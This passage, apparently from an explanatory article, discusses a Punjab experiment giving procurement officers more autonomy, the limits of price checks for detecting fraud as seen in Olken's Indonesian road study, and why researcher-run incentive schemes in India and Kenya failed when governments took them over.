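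Bandiera and colleagues looked for signs that autonomy had led to scandals, because the average fall in prices might have concealed a few very high ones. They found that prices also fell at the expensive end of the range. The researchers estimate that scandals would have to cost more than 10 million rupees, about $100,000, to justify the old rules in the offices they studied.

This is reassuring about common overcharging, but not about rare disasters. If one office in 1,000 suffered a major fraud each year and autonomy tripled that risk, a group of 150 autonomous offices would still have a 64% chance of getting through the year without one. The researchers also left out the most expensive 1% of purchases for each good, because most of those records contained typing errors.

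Checking prices can miss theft altogether. In the Indonesian villages, the reported prices of materials were almost exactly right, and nearly all the missing money came from false quantities. Olken found this only by digging up the roads. In Punjab, autonomy did not increase the amounts officers ordered, and random visits found no false descriptions of the goods. But telling whether a contractor had used enough steel in a hospital's foundations would be harder for visitors than inspecting a box of pens.

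The Punjab experiment was also limited because it lasted two years and mostly involved people who already had their jobs. In the long run, giving officers more freedom might attract more dishonest people to become officers and fewer to become auditors.

Researchers also did some of the work that governments would normally have to do. In Punjab, they supplied the data behind the bonus rankings and helped run the committee. Bandiera and colleagues cite an Indian scheme that paid teachers according to attendance recorded by cameras. It worked when researchers ran it, but a similar government scheme failed because the staff responsible for penalties did not impose them. In Kenya, a contract for teachers that had worked under an international charity failed under government supervision.
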